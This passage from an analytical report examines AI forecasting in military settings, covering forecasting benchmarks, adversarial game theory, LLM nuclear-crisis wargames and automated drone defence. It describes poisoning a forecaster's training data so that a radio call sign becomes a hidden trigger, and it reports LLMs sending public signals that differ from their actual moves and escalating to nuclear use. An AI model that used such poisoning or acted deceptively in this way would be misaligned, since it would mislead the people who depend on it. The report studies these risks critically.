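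Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, thought this too generous. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and keep revising their forecasts. It also objects to the questions. The market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate records are a strong guide to both answers, and neither question is much like one about a new geopolitical crisis. Months earlier, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters had warned that with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually beat the human score by luck.

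Then there is the matter of copying. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's own probability for each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026, on an index that converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score into 100 × (1 − √score), so higher is better:

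| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
| The benchmark's basic models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The benchmark's basic models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they could have copied. None demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so their parity with Cassi's system still stands. But that parity may not carry over to military questions that have no busy public market, such as whether four particular supply ships will turn towards an island tonight. The 51.5 is probably too pessimistic a guide to such questions, though, because the basic models also could not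 look up current news.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Another comparison already avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because the forecasting website Metaculus regularly gives its professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. In its early 2026 tournament, 173 AI systems forecast on 297 scored questions. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, though a small AI lead was also within Metaculus's margin of error. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

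By summer 2026 the gap between the professionals and the AI systems was down to 0.26 points, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in a separate Metaculus contest open to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who enter that contest are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months.

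The claim of rough parity on questions of that kind is therefore well supported, and it no longer depends on forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's objection to the choice of questions is harder to dismiss.

All of these contests concern future events, so LLMs cannot have learned the outcomes in training. A military that tested an LLM on the crises of 2022 might overrate it because the model's training data described how those crises ended. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites this problem as a reason to doubt several earlier claims of superhuman forecasting, and warns that models cannot set aside information they were trained on. Defence ministries that report success on past data should explain how they kept the outcomes from the model.

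### Data, judgment and surprise

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay considered what would follow from better machine forecasts. They argued that as prediction becomes easier, the other parts of a decision become more valuable, namely the data needed to make predictions and the judgment about what to use them for. War tends to supply poor data and disputed aims, so they expected AI to make people more important to armed forces. They also expected enemies to attack each other's data and judgment.

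Forecasts have become much cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. The newer results also support Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about the importance of data. Showing the benchmark's basic models a market price raised their index by about 16 points. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which a system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without its search tool. Red can corrupt Blue's drone footage more easily than it can corrupt the whole internet, for example by putting decoy launchers in a field where the drones will film them.

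The evidence on judgment is more mixed, partly because people use the word for two different abilities. One is a feel for how events tend to go. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, concludes that this feel matters less than the forecaster used to think, because an AI system can research the historical record in far more detail than a person has time for. The other ability, which is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgment, is deciding which outcomes matter and how much to risk for them. Telling the Future comes close to agreeing with them on this, suggesting that the real challenge may be working out how to use accurate forecasts.

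RAID supports the same conclusion, since much better predictions of Red's movements made little difference to the battles. But none of these tests shows that a human has to make the judgment. The forecasting contests also do not show whether officers will keep deciding what is worth losing or accept the weights that a supplier built into their decision-support system.

Brenner (2025/26) argues that AI improves short-term forecasts without ending strategic surprise. Recent results show that "short-term" can now mean months. RAID's forecasts covered the next half hour, whereas LLM-based systems now match excellent forecasters on public events months away, including some one-off events. A government that used such a system to analyze its rivals' newspapers might notice preparations for war earlier.

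Forecasting a surprise attack differs from forecasting the temperature in July 2026 because the attacker chooses the date and tries to make the evidence misleading. A country with good forecasts can also be surprised. Suppose Red goes through ten crises that look identical from outside and attacks in one of them. The best available forecast is 10 per cent each time, which gives an excellent average Brier score of 0.09, but the attack still comes in a week when Blue's software rated it unlikely.

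AI progress is a peacetime example of forecasters missing a break with the past. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September, so the forecast scores about 0.90. One miss proves little, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20, but forecasters had underestimated AI year after year. They usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which may work badly when a technology is changing quickly. So Brenner's claim still holds after the new results, although AI forecasts are now useful further ahead.

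### Which military questions suit AI forecasts

AI forecasts are most accurate when there are many similar past cases, the outcome is soon known, and nobody is trying to make the forecast fail. Many military questions meet these conditions, such as how many spare engines a fleet will need next month. Predicting the next day's drone strikes on a busy sector comes fairly close, as long as the enemy keeps its habits.

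Commanders often need forecasts that depend on their own choices, such as whether Red will attack if Blue moves its launchers forward. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

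Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Blue's records may show that attacks often followed reinforcement, simply because commanders reinforce when they expect trouble. Software could learn this pattern, and a commander could take it to mean that reinforcement *causes* attack. The institute is studying the difference between correlation and causation with a computer strategy game, which, unlike a real crisis, researchers can reload and replay with one decision changed.

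| Military question | Closest evidence | What to expect of an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Red's infantry be in half an hour? | RAID | Better than a small staff if sensors can see most of them |
| Will Red's parliament extend conscription by March? | ForecastBench, Metaculus | About as good as the best people |
| Which border districts will see fighting next year? | VIEWS | Useful, but hard to improve on recent history |
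| Will Red attack this week, after years of peace? | Outbreaks in VIEWS | Poor on timing |
| How will Red react if Blue moves its launchers? | Tests of conditional questions | Probably worse than top human forecasters |
| How strong will Red's drone fleet be in five years? | Forecasts of AI progress | Largely untested, with a risk of missing sudden change |

Blue's staff may see all six answers on the same screen, each as a number. An officer who has watched the infantry forecast come true all month could easily trust the attack forecast just as much, although the infantry forecast's record is no evidence that the attack forecast is accurate.

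## When each side's AI tries to predict the other's

Predicting an enemy differs from predicting a storm because the enemy can learn of the forecast and change its plans. Red's commanders might learn from a captured document, or from where Blue's troops are digging, that Blue expects a landing in the north. They can then land in the south, so a forecast that was correct may become wrong once Blue acts on it.

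### A guarding game

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, shows how much a forecaster can achieve against such an enemy. Suppose the disputed island has a northern beach and a southern one, and Blue has enough troops to guard only one of them. Blue and Red choose at the same time. These are illustrative chances that Red breaks through:

| | Blue guards the north | Blue guards the south |
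|---|---|---|
| Red lands in the north | 20% | 80% |
| Red lands in the south | 60% | 10% |

Blue does better with a mixed strategy than by always guarding the same beach, provided it gets the probabilities right. Red's chances are better in the north whether or not it faces guards where it lands, which gives Blue a reason to guard the north more often. But if Blue always guards the north, Red can land in the south and succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in the north if Blue always guards the south.

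Let g be the probability that Blue guards the north. Red's chance of success is then

- in the north: 0.2g + 0.8(1 − g) = 0.8 − 0.6g
- in the south: 0.6g + 0.1(1 − g) = 0.1 + 0.5g

Red will choose the beach where it is more likely to succeed, so Blue's best g makes Red's chances equal on both. This happens at g = 7/11, or about 64 per cent, and Red then succeeds 42 per cent of the time on either beach. The same method gives Red's best mixture, which is to land in the north 5/11 of the time, or about 45 per cent. The north is Red's better beach, but Red uses it less than half the time because Blue is usually there.

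If Red sticks to this mixture, no forecaster can help Blue do better. Even if Blue's software has analysed thousands of landings and estimated the 45 per cent probability exactly, Red will still succeed 42 per cent of the time whichever beach Blue guards. The software's average Brier score will be about 0.248, hardly better than always forecasting 50 per cent, and more data on Red's past landings will not lower it.

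Randomizing makes Red harder to predict, but it doesn't stop Blue from observing what Red does. If a drone films Red's ships after they have turned north, and Blue still has time to move its troops, randomizing no longer helps Red. If Blue could always do this, Red would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time with the same mixture, and 20 per cent of the time with the best one. Fast sensors and mobile reserves might therefore help Blue more than a better predictive model.

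Forecasting does help when Red has habits. Suppose Red lands in the north 60 per cent of the time because its captains know the northern channel. If Blue's software detects this and Blue guards the north every time, Red's success rate falls from 42 to 36 per cent. But Blue is now predictable too, and if Red notices, it can switch to the south and succeed 60 per cent of the time. Blue therefore gains 6 points if Red doesn't notice and loses 18 if it does, so the policy is worthwhile only if Red fails to notice at least three-quarters of the time.

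LLMs have not been good at games like this one. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had them play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker won a point for picking the same place as the hider and lost a point otherwise, and the hider's score was the reverse. A player who tosses a coin every round will average zero against any opponent. Against a program that models how its opponent learns, the largest version of the LLM Qwen2.5 did worse than that, averaging −13 points per match as seeker and −16 as hider, while the smallest version lost by less.

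Training helped against some opponents much more than others. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices, one LLM averaged +38 as seeker and +33 as hider against an opponent that repeated its last choice after a win and switched after a loss. It scored about +1 in both roles against the program that models learning, and −9 and −18 against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A supplier that demonstrates its forecaster against a rigid simulated enemy could honestly report excellent results that the forecaster would not achieve against an enemy who adapts.

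Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 was much better at using knowledge of an opponent's beliefs than at inferring them. When they told it what the opponent currently believed, it picked the best action in 96 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 67 per cent. In a separate test, it had to work out those beliefs from the record of play, and its estimates were less accurate than answering 50 per cent every time. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may have narrowed the gap. But enemy commanders' beliefs are among the hardest things for an intelligence service to supply.

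### Fooling a forecaster

Red can do more than make itself unpredictable. It can also try to push Blue's forecast in a direction that suits it.

The simplest way is to plant false evidence about the present. Red could moor inflatable landing craft opposite the northern beach, wait for Blue's software to raise its forecast of a northern landing, and land in the south. If the deception works, Red's chance of success rises from 42 to 60 per cent. But the trick will stop working once Blue learns that visible landing craft are usually dummies. Blue will then treat them as a sign of a southern landing, and Red can display real ones and land in the north. Eventually Blue will learn almost nothing from a sighting that Red can fake cheaply. Evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a field hospital and a month's supply of fuel moving to the coast, will stay useful for longer.

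One side can create a false pattern in the other's data by staging real events. Suppose Blue's records contain ten occasions when Red loaded its supply ships at night, and landings followed two of them. Blue's model will give the next night loading a 20 per cent chance of leading to a landing. Red then loads its ships at night 31 more times and sends them home each time. The records now contain two landings in 41 loadings, so the forecast drops below 5 per cent, the threshold Blue calculated earlier for reinforcing the island. Then Red loads the ships again and attacks. Blue's software counted correctly, but it treated the loadings as independent of its own forecasts, when Red had arranged them to bring the forecast down.

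Red could also corrupt the training data directly, by breaking into a database or passing false reports to Blue's informants. It might add records of a few hundred invented days on which a certain radio call sign was on the air and nothing happened. A model trained on these records could learn that the call sign means a quiet day, and Red could then transmit it on the morning of an attack. Ordinary testing might miss this, because the call sign never appears in the genuine test days, and the model will seem to predict any invented ones correctly.

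Blue has some defences. It can keep a protected copy of its older data, check whether different kinds of sensors agree, and look for forecasts that depend heavily on one signal. It can also vary its response to a given forecast, which makes the forecast less worth manipulating.

Interfering with an enemy's software can also be dangerous for the side that does it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that states countering a rival's algorithms must take care not to blind the rival and so trigger a "dead hand", a fast, automated nuclear launch system that the Soviet Union developed. Even without such a system, generals who suddenly cannot see what the other side is doing may assume that an attack has begun.

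### LLMs that forecast each other in a nuclear crisis

In the guarding game, Blue loses whatever Red gains. But in a crisis both sides can lose, and each has reasons to want some of its behaviour to be predictable. Blue would like Red to forecast correctly that Blue will defend the island and will not attack first. However, a forecaster can treat Blue's reputation for restraint as a pattern and rely on it too much.

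In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested LLMs in this kind of contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each LLM wrote an assessment of the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

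The LLMs chose from 30 options, which they saw only as descriptions. Payne gave each option a hidden number on an escalation scale. Complete surrender was −95, withdrawing to the starting positions was 0, a full-scale conventional assault was 80, a nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850, and strategic nuclear war was 1,000. The accuracy of the forecasts in points on this scale was:

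| Model | Average error | Average tendency | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne's main text gives the average errors for the nine open-ended games, which had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, but the appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament. Payne calls the forecasts generally accurate, but that is hard to judge without the score of a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. The steps on the scale are also very uneven, so an 85-point error near the bottom is more than the distance between a diplomatic protest and a full-scale invasion, while near the top it is less than a single step.

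The worst forecasts came in the 12 games with a known deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was cautious in the open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models, but it won six out of eight games with a deadline.

In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration (250 on the scale), but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and won. In a 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725). The forecasts were too low by 600 and 625 points.

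GPT-5.2 had shown restraint on turns when it had little to lose by waiting, but as the deadline approached, waiting meant certain defeat. The forecasting failure is another case of distribution shift. More data about the earlier turns would not have prevented it, but asking what the opponent stood to lose on the last turn might have. Gemini came close to this reasoning in another game, where it wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat.

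Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built its reputation on purpose. It makes little difference to a forecaster, because an honest record of restraint looks the same as a false one until the last turn. Real crises have deadlines too, such as an ultimatum, the start of the typhoon season or the day an army runs out of shells. However, Payne's deadline games also had different storylines from the open-ended ones, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

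### Why the games turned nuclear

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, which became the study's best-known result. The count covers every action at 450 or above, though two of the options above that level are threats. A single such action by either side is enough for a game to be counted. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, even the most aggressive of the three models chose options at or above that level at most 11 per cent of the time.

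All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident under the game's rules. Whenever an LLM chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance was greater if the LLM had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. At 10 per cent, a side that took ten such actions had a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 chose 950, a final warning, in one game and 725 in another, and the program raised both to 1,000, which is all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, in a scenario whose instructions had warned that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation.

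Payne included accidents to test whether a country could explain one and whether its rival could recognise it. That is worth testing, but the accident rule only made actions more violent, whereas real accidents can also prevent them, as when an order fails to arrive or a missile fails to launch. According to the forum critique, there were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and both of GPT-5.2's jumps to all-out war ended the game at once, leaving no chance for an explanation.

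The LLMs also never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest move they made was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Payne suggests that this may be because training makes escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or because the LLMs treated every concession as a disaster for their reputation.

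The scoring may explain the absence of concessions more simply. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a large enough lead won the game. Neither side could win by reaching a settlement that left both better off than a war. An LLM that conceded would usually have fallen behind, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence about what the same model would advise a government that mainly wanted to avoid a war.

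*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own goals and describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

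Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that LLMs have learned from a literature full of threats and resolve, with relatively little about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data.

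Both explanations could be right, since an explicit goal may bring out a tendency that the training texts created. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference. They propose varying the two separately, which they estimate would take a few hundred runs of a single model.

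### Other tests of escalation

Worries about automation and escalation are older than LLMs. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) cites a 2021 study which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The policy brief accompanied an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which eight invented countries, all run by the same LLM, chose daily from 27 actions for two weeks. All five LLMs they tested escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a game ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, which suggests that this training made the others escalate less.

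Max Lamparth and colleagues added a comparison with 107 national security experts, using an invented crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the LLMs were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The LLMs also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents, a serious weakness in a forecaster. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

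Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed how easily a user can change the result. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, that had little safety training. One of their changes was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The other was to add a few dozen words to an instruction of about 1,800 words. Each country's average escalation score, over ten runs, was:

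| Condition | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added request to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Added request to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

When the models were asked to consider de-escalation, nuclear actions disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Their results show that the escalation in Rivera's games was not a fixed property of LLMs. But if a few dozen words can make a model much more peaceful, different instructions could probably make it more aggressive, as happened when League and Dawson gave one side a goal. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. GPT-5.2 was similarly restrained in Payne's open-ended games, and it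 lost every one that it played against another model. A government whose model kept losing this way might well rewrite the instructions to make it more aggressive.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, is the largest test so far. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country had to decide and how the text described the threat. Eight LLMs each answered the resulting 9,514 questions five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

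The LLMs chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM) of their responses. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude never did.

This looks much less alarming than Payne's 95 per cent, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Much of the difference may come from what each study counted. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rewards for escalation, the accidents, the fact that Payne also counted threats, and each side's moves provoking the other.

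The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and the rate varied by model from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the questions, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one.

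The LLMs chose nuclear options at an average rate of 31 per cent when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since countries do have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and GLM and by 8 for DeepSeek. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the LLMs are more or less cautious than officials would be. Its menu of options was also restrictive. When a small follow-up added "none of the above", the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses to escalation questions.

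### From role-play to military use

Playing a president in a game is a different task from helping a staff officer. Armed forces mostly want LLMs to summarise intelligence, draft plans and play the enemy in exercises. A person then decides what to do with the output, and none of these experiments measured how often people would follow bad advice from an LLM.

The systems also differ. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American projects such as Thunderforge, which uses LLMs to draft and wargame plans for military commands, and Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted for military work. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with three publicly available models, and all three attacked civilian targets in some of them. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. Drinkall does not claim that these results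 predict what adapted military systems will do, but they do show that the choice of supplier can affect how much harm to civilians a plan is likely to involve.

The exact rates of nuclear use or escalation in these studies should therefore carry little weight in judging a deployed system, but the evidence that LLMs choose inconsistently should carry more. LLMs from different companies, in very different experiments, changed their choices when researchers altered the wording, goal, deadline or country, and often when researchers altered nothing. A supplier might be able to fix this for a particular military system, but a buyer should ask to see the results of running the same scenario repeatedly.

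The role-play results are more directly relevant when an LLM's task is to play the enemy. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about the Arctic in which people from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI. It concludes that AI can keep up effective adversary behaviour and put human decision-makers under pressure. That makes it useful for training, but a wargame cannot show whether the AI behaved as Russia's leaders would.

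Other results give reasons for doubt. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs the same crisis exercises as groups of students. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second, after events had moved on. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about how to outwit an opponent. In Payne's games, LLMs did almost the opposite, writing at length about exploiting each other's weaknesses. The difference suggests that how an LLM behaves as an adversary depends largely on how the exercise is set up.

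An LLM may also replay history instead of responding to the situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson describe, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Blue's planners could easily miss this fault in a simulated Red, because a Red that repeats its past behaviour will look realistic until the real Red does something new.

Forecasts can also influence an LLM's advice. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate, from 0 to 100, whether to order an invasion, and varied seven facts in the briefing. Raising the chance of a quick victory from at most 30 per cent to at least 70 per cent increased the score by about 23 points. Only strong public support for the war had a larger effect. High expected civilian or military deaths lowered the score by much less. Most of the other models tested followed a similar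 pattern, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave slightly lower scores when a quick victory was likely.

It is reasonable for an LLM adviser's recommendation to depend on the chance of winning. But if Blue gave it a forecast as fragile as the one in the Lanchester example, a small measurement error could make the adviser recommend an attack much more strongly. Red could accidentally cause the same effect by hiding its best units too well.

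Two rivals might also use the same model, or close relatives of it, since many of the best LLMs are on sale to anyone or free to download. League and Dawson point out that knowing which AI an adversary uses, and for which problems, could make the adversary's decisions easier to predict. The low temperature setting that calmed Elbaum and Panter's simulated countries would make prediction easier still, because the model would give nearly the same answer every time.

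A high temperature would not solve the problem. It makes the answers vary, but nobody has chosen how likely each answer is, so the probabilities are unlikely to match the 64 and 36 per cent that the guarding game requires of Blue. Red could ask its own copy of the model Blue's likely question a thousand times and estimate how often each answer comes up. Blue's commander, who asks once, might never learn that the model often gives a different answer.

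## How autonomous systems counter other autonomous systems

A warship's crew may have less than a minute and a half to stop a missile. If the missile flies just above the waves, the ship's radar cannot detect it until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at just under the speed of sound would then reach the ship in about 80 seconds, and one three times as fast in less than 30. In that time an officer would have to notice a dot on a screen, decide that it was a missile, choose a weapon and give the order to fire.

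Navies therefore automated the whole sequence. The Phalanx gun, which entered service with the US Navy in 1980, identifies which objects are threats, tracks and shoots at missiles, and checks whether it has hit them. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode. Missile defences on land use similar automation. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, calculates where each incoming rocket will land and doesn't fire at those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors.

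At sea, automatic fire is fairly safe because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 1,000 kilometres an hour. Mistakes are easier to make over land. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system classified each aircraft as an enemy missile.

The Geran-2, a long-range attack drone that is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, flies at up to about 240 kilometres an hour, so a city 480 kilometres from the launch site has at least two hours before it arrives. That gives people plenty of time to deal with one drone, but not with 500 in one night. Defenders are automating much of their work against drones because there are too many for people to handle, whereas they automated ship defence because attacks came too fast.

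### From detection to assessment

A defence has to detect an object, classify it, assign a defender to it, engage it and assess the result. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes how Ukraine has automated much of this work.

*Detection* is difficult because Shaheds often fly too low for older radars. Ukraine put thousands of microphones on towers and utility poles, and it uses software to pick out the sound of a Shahed's engine because no staff could listen to every microphone all night. Unlike radars, the microphones emit no signals that would help Russia find them.

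*Classification* means deciding whether the object is an armed drone, a decoy, a bird or a friendly aircraft. Russia's Gerbera, a cheap foam decoy, looks much like an armed Geran on radar. Ukrainian analysts have trained algorithms on flight patterns, sounds and sensor readings to tell the two apart. An operator checking hundreds of objects one by one would not finish before most of the armed drones arrived.

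The defence then has to assign its gun crews, missiles and interceptor drones to targets. An officer with a map can do this for three drones, but ten defenders and ten drones can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, and the best pairing can change whenever a drone turns. Ukraine's Virazh network combines data from microphones, heat sensors and radars, predicts each drone's path and ranks the targets for mobile gun teams. Its forecasts cover only the rest of a flight, while a model such as Model 13 covers the next day.

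How much automation the engagement itself needs depends on the weapon. A gun crew can aim at a slow drone with a searchlight and a good sight. An interceptor drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres every second, and its radio link may fail just before it reaches the target, so software can take over the steering at the end. Soldiers near the front have even less time to respond, only 36 seconds if sensors detect a small attack drone one kilometre away flying at 100 kilometres an hour.

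*Assessment* can save a lot of ammunition. Suppose Blue has 40 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, and Red sends 20 drones. If Blue fires two interceptors at every drone straight away, it uses all 40, and an average of 0.8 drones get through. If it fires one at each drone, checks which are still flying and fires again only at those, the same average of 0.8 get through, but Blue uses only 24 interceptors on average and has 16 left for the next wave. The check has to be quick because any surviving drone keeps flying towards its target.

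### When attackers outnumber the defence

Those 16 spare interceptors exist only because the attack was small. Suppose now that Blue can make 40 engagements in total during an attack, again with an 80 per cent chance of success each. It can then stop 32 drones on average, however many Red sends:

| Drones in the attack | Stopped | Get through | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
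| 50 | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| 100 | 32 | 68 | 32% |

Doubling the attack from 50 to 100 drones nearly quadruples the number that get through. Each of the first 40 drones has only a one-in-five chance of getting through, because Blue has a shot to fire at it. Beyond 40, Blue has no shots left and every extra drone gets through, which military analysts call saturation.

More accurate weapons help little once a defence is saturated. If a defence can make 40 engagements against 100 drones, 68 drones get through at an 80 per cent success rate, 64 at 90 per cent and 60 with perfect accuracy. Doubling the number of engagements to 80 at the original 80 per cent success rate lets only 36 through.

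Decoys let an attacker saturate a defence more cheaply. If half of Red's 100 drones are decoys and Blue cannot tell which, about 20 of Blue's 40 engagements will be against armed drones. Blue will stop about 16 of the 50 armed drones, and the other 34 will get through. If Blue could identify every decoy, it could aim all 40 shots at armed drones, and only about 18 would get through. Software that recognises decoys can therefore help a defender as much as a large stock of extra interceptors.

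Russian attacks usually begin with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys to saturate Ukraine's defences, followed closely by tens of cruise missiles, according to Justin Bronk of the London think tank RUSI. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) summarises his analysis. Russian factories were producing more than 6,000 attack drones a month.

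Ukraine nevertheless often intercepts more than 85 per cent of Shahed-type drones, according to CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026). It has done far worse against ballistic missiles, which are much faster, stopping only 10.2 per cent of them in 2026. Even at an 85 per cent interception rate, 90 drones would get through in an attack by 600. Nor can planners tell from that rate how close the defence is to saturation. In the illustrative example, a planner who had only seen attacks by 40 drones would expect to stop 80 in an attack by 100, but would stop 32.

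### The cost of stopping a drone

How many engagements a country can afford depends partly on what each one costs. In 2022 Ukraine was firing missiles that cost more than $1 million at drones that cost between $20,000 and $50,000 to build. Kostiuk and colleagues put the cost ratio at roughly 26 to 1 in Russia's favour, based on a $1.3 million S-300 missile and a $50,000 drone. Estimates of the drone's price vary, and elsewhere Kostiuk and colleagues give a range of $30,000 to $80,000.

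| Interceptor | Its price | Target | Its price | Defender's spending per dollar of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-300 missile | $1.3 million | Shahed-type drone | $20,000–80,000 | $16–65 |
| Missile from an F-35 fighter | Almost $2 million | Gerbera decoy | $10,000 | About $200 |
| Interceptor drone | $1,000–2,500 | Shahed-type drone | $20,000–80,000 | 1–13 cents |

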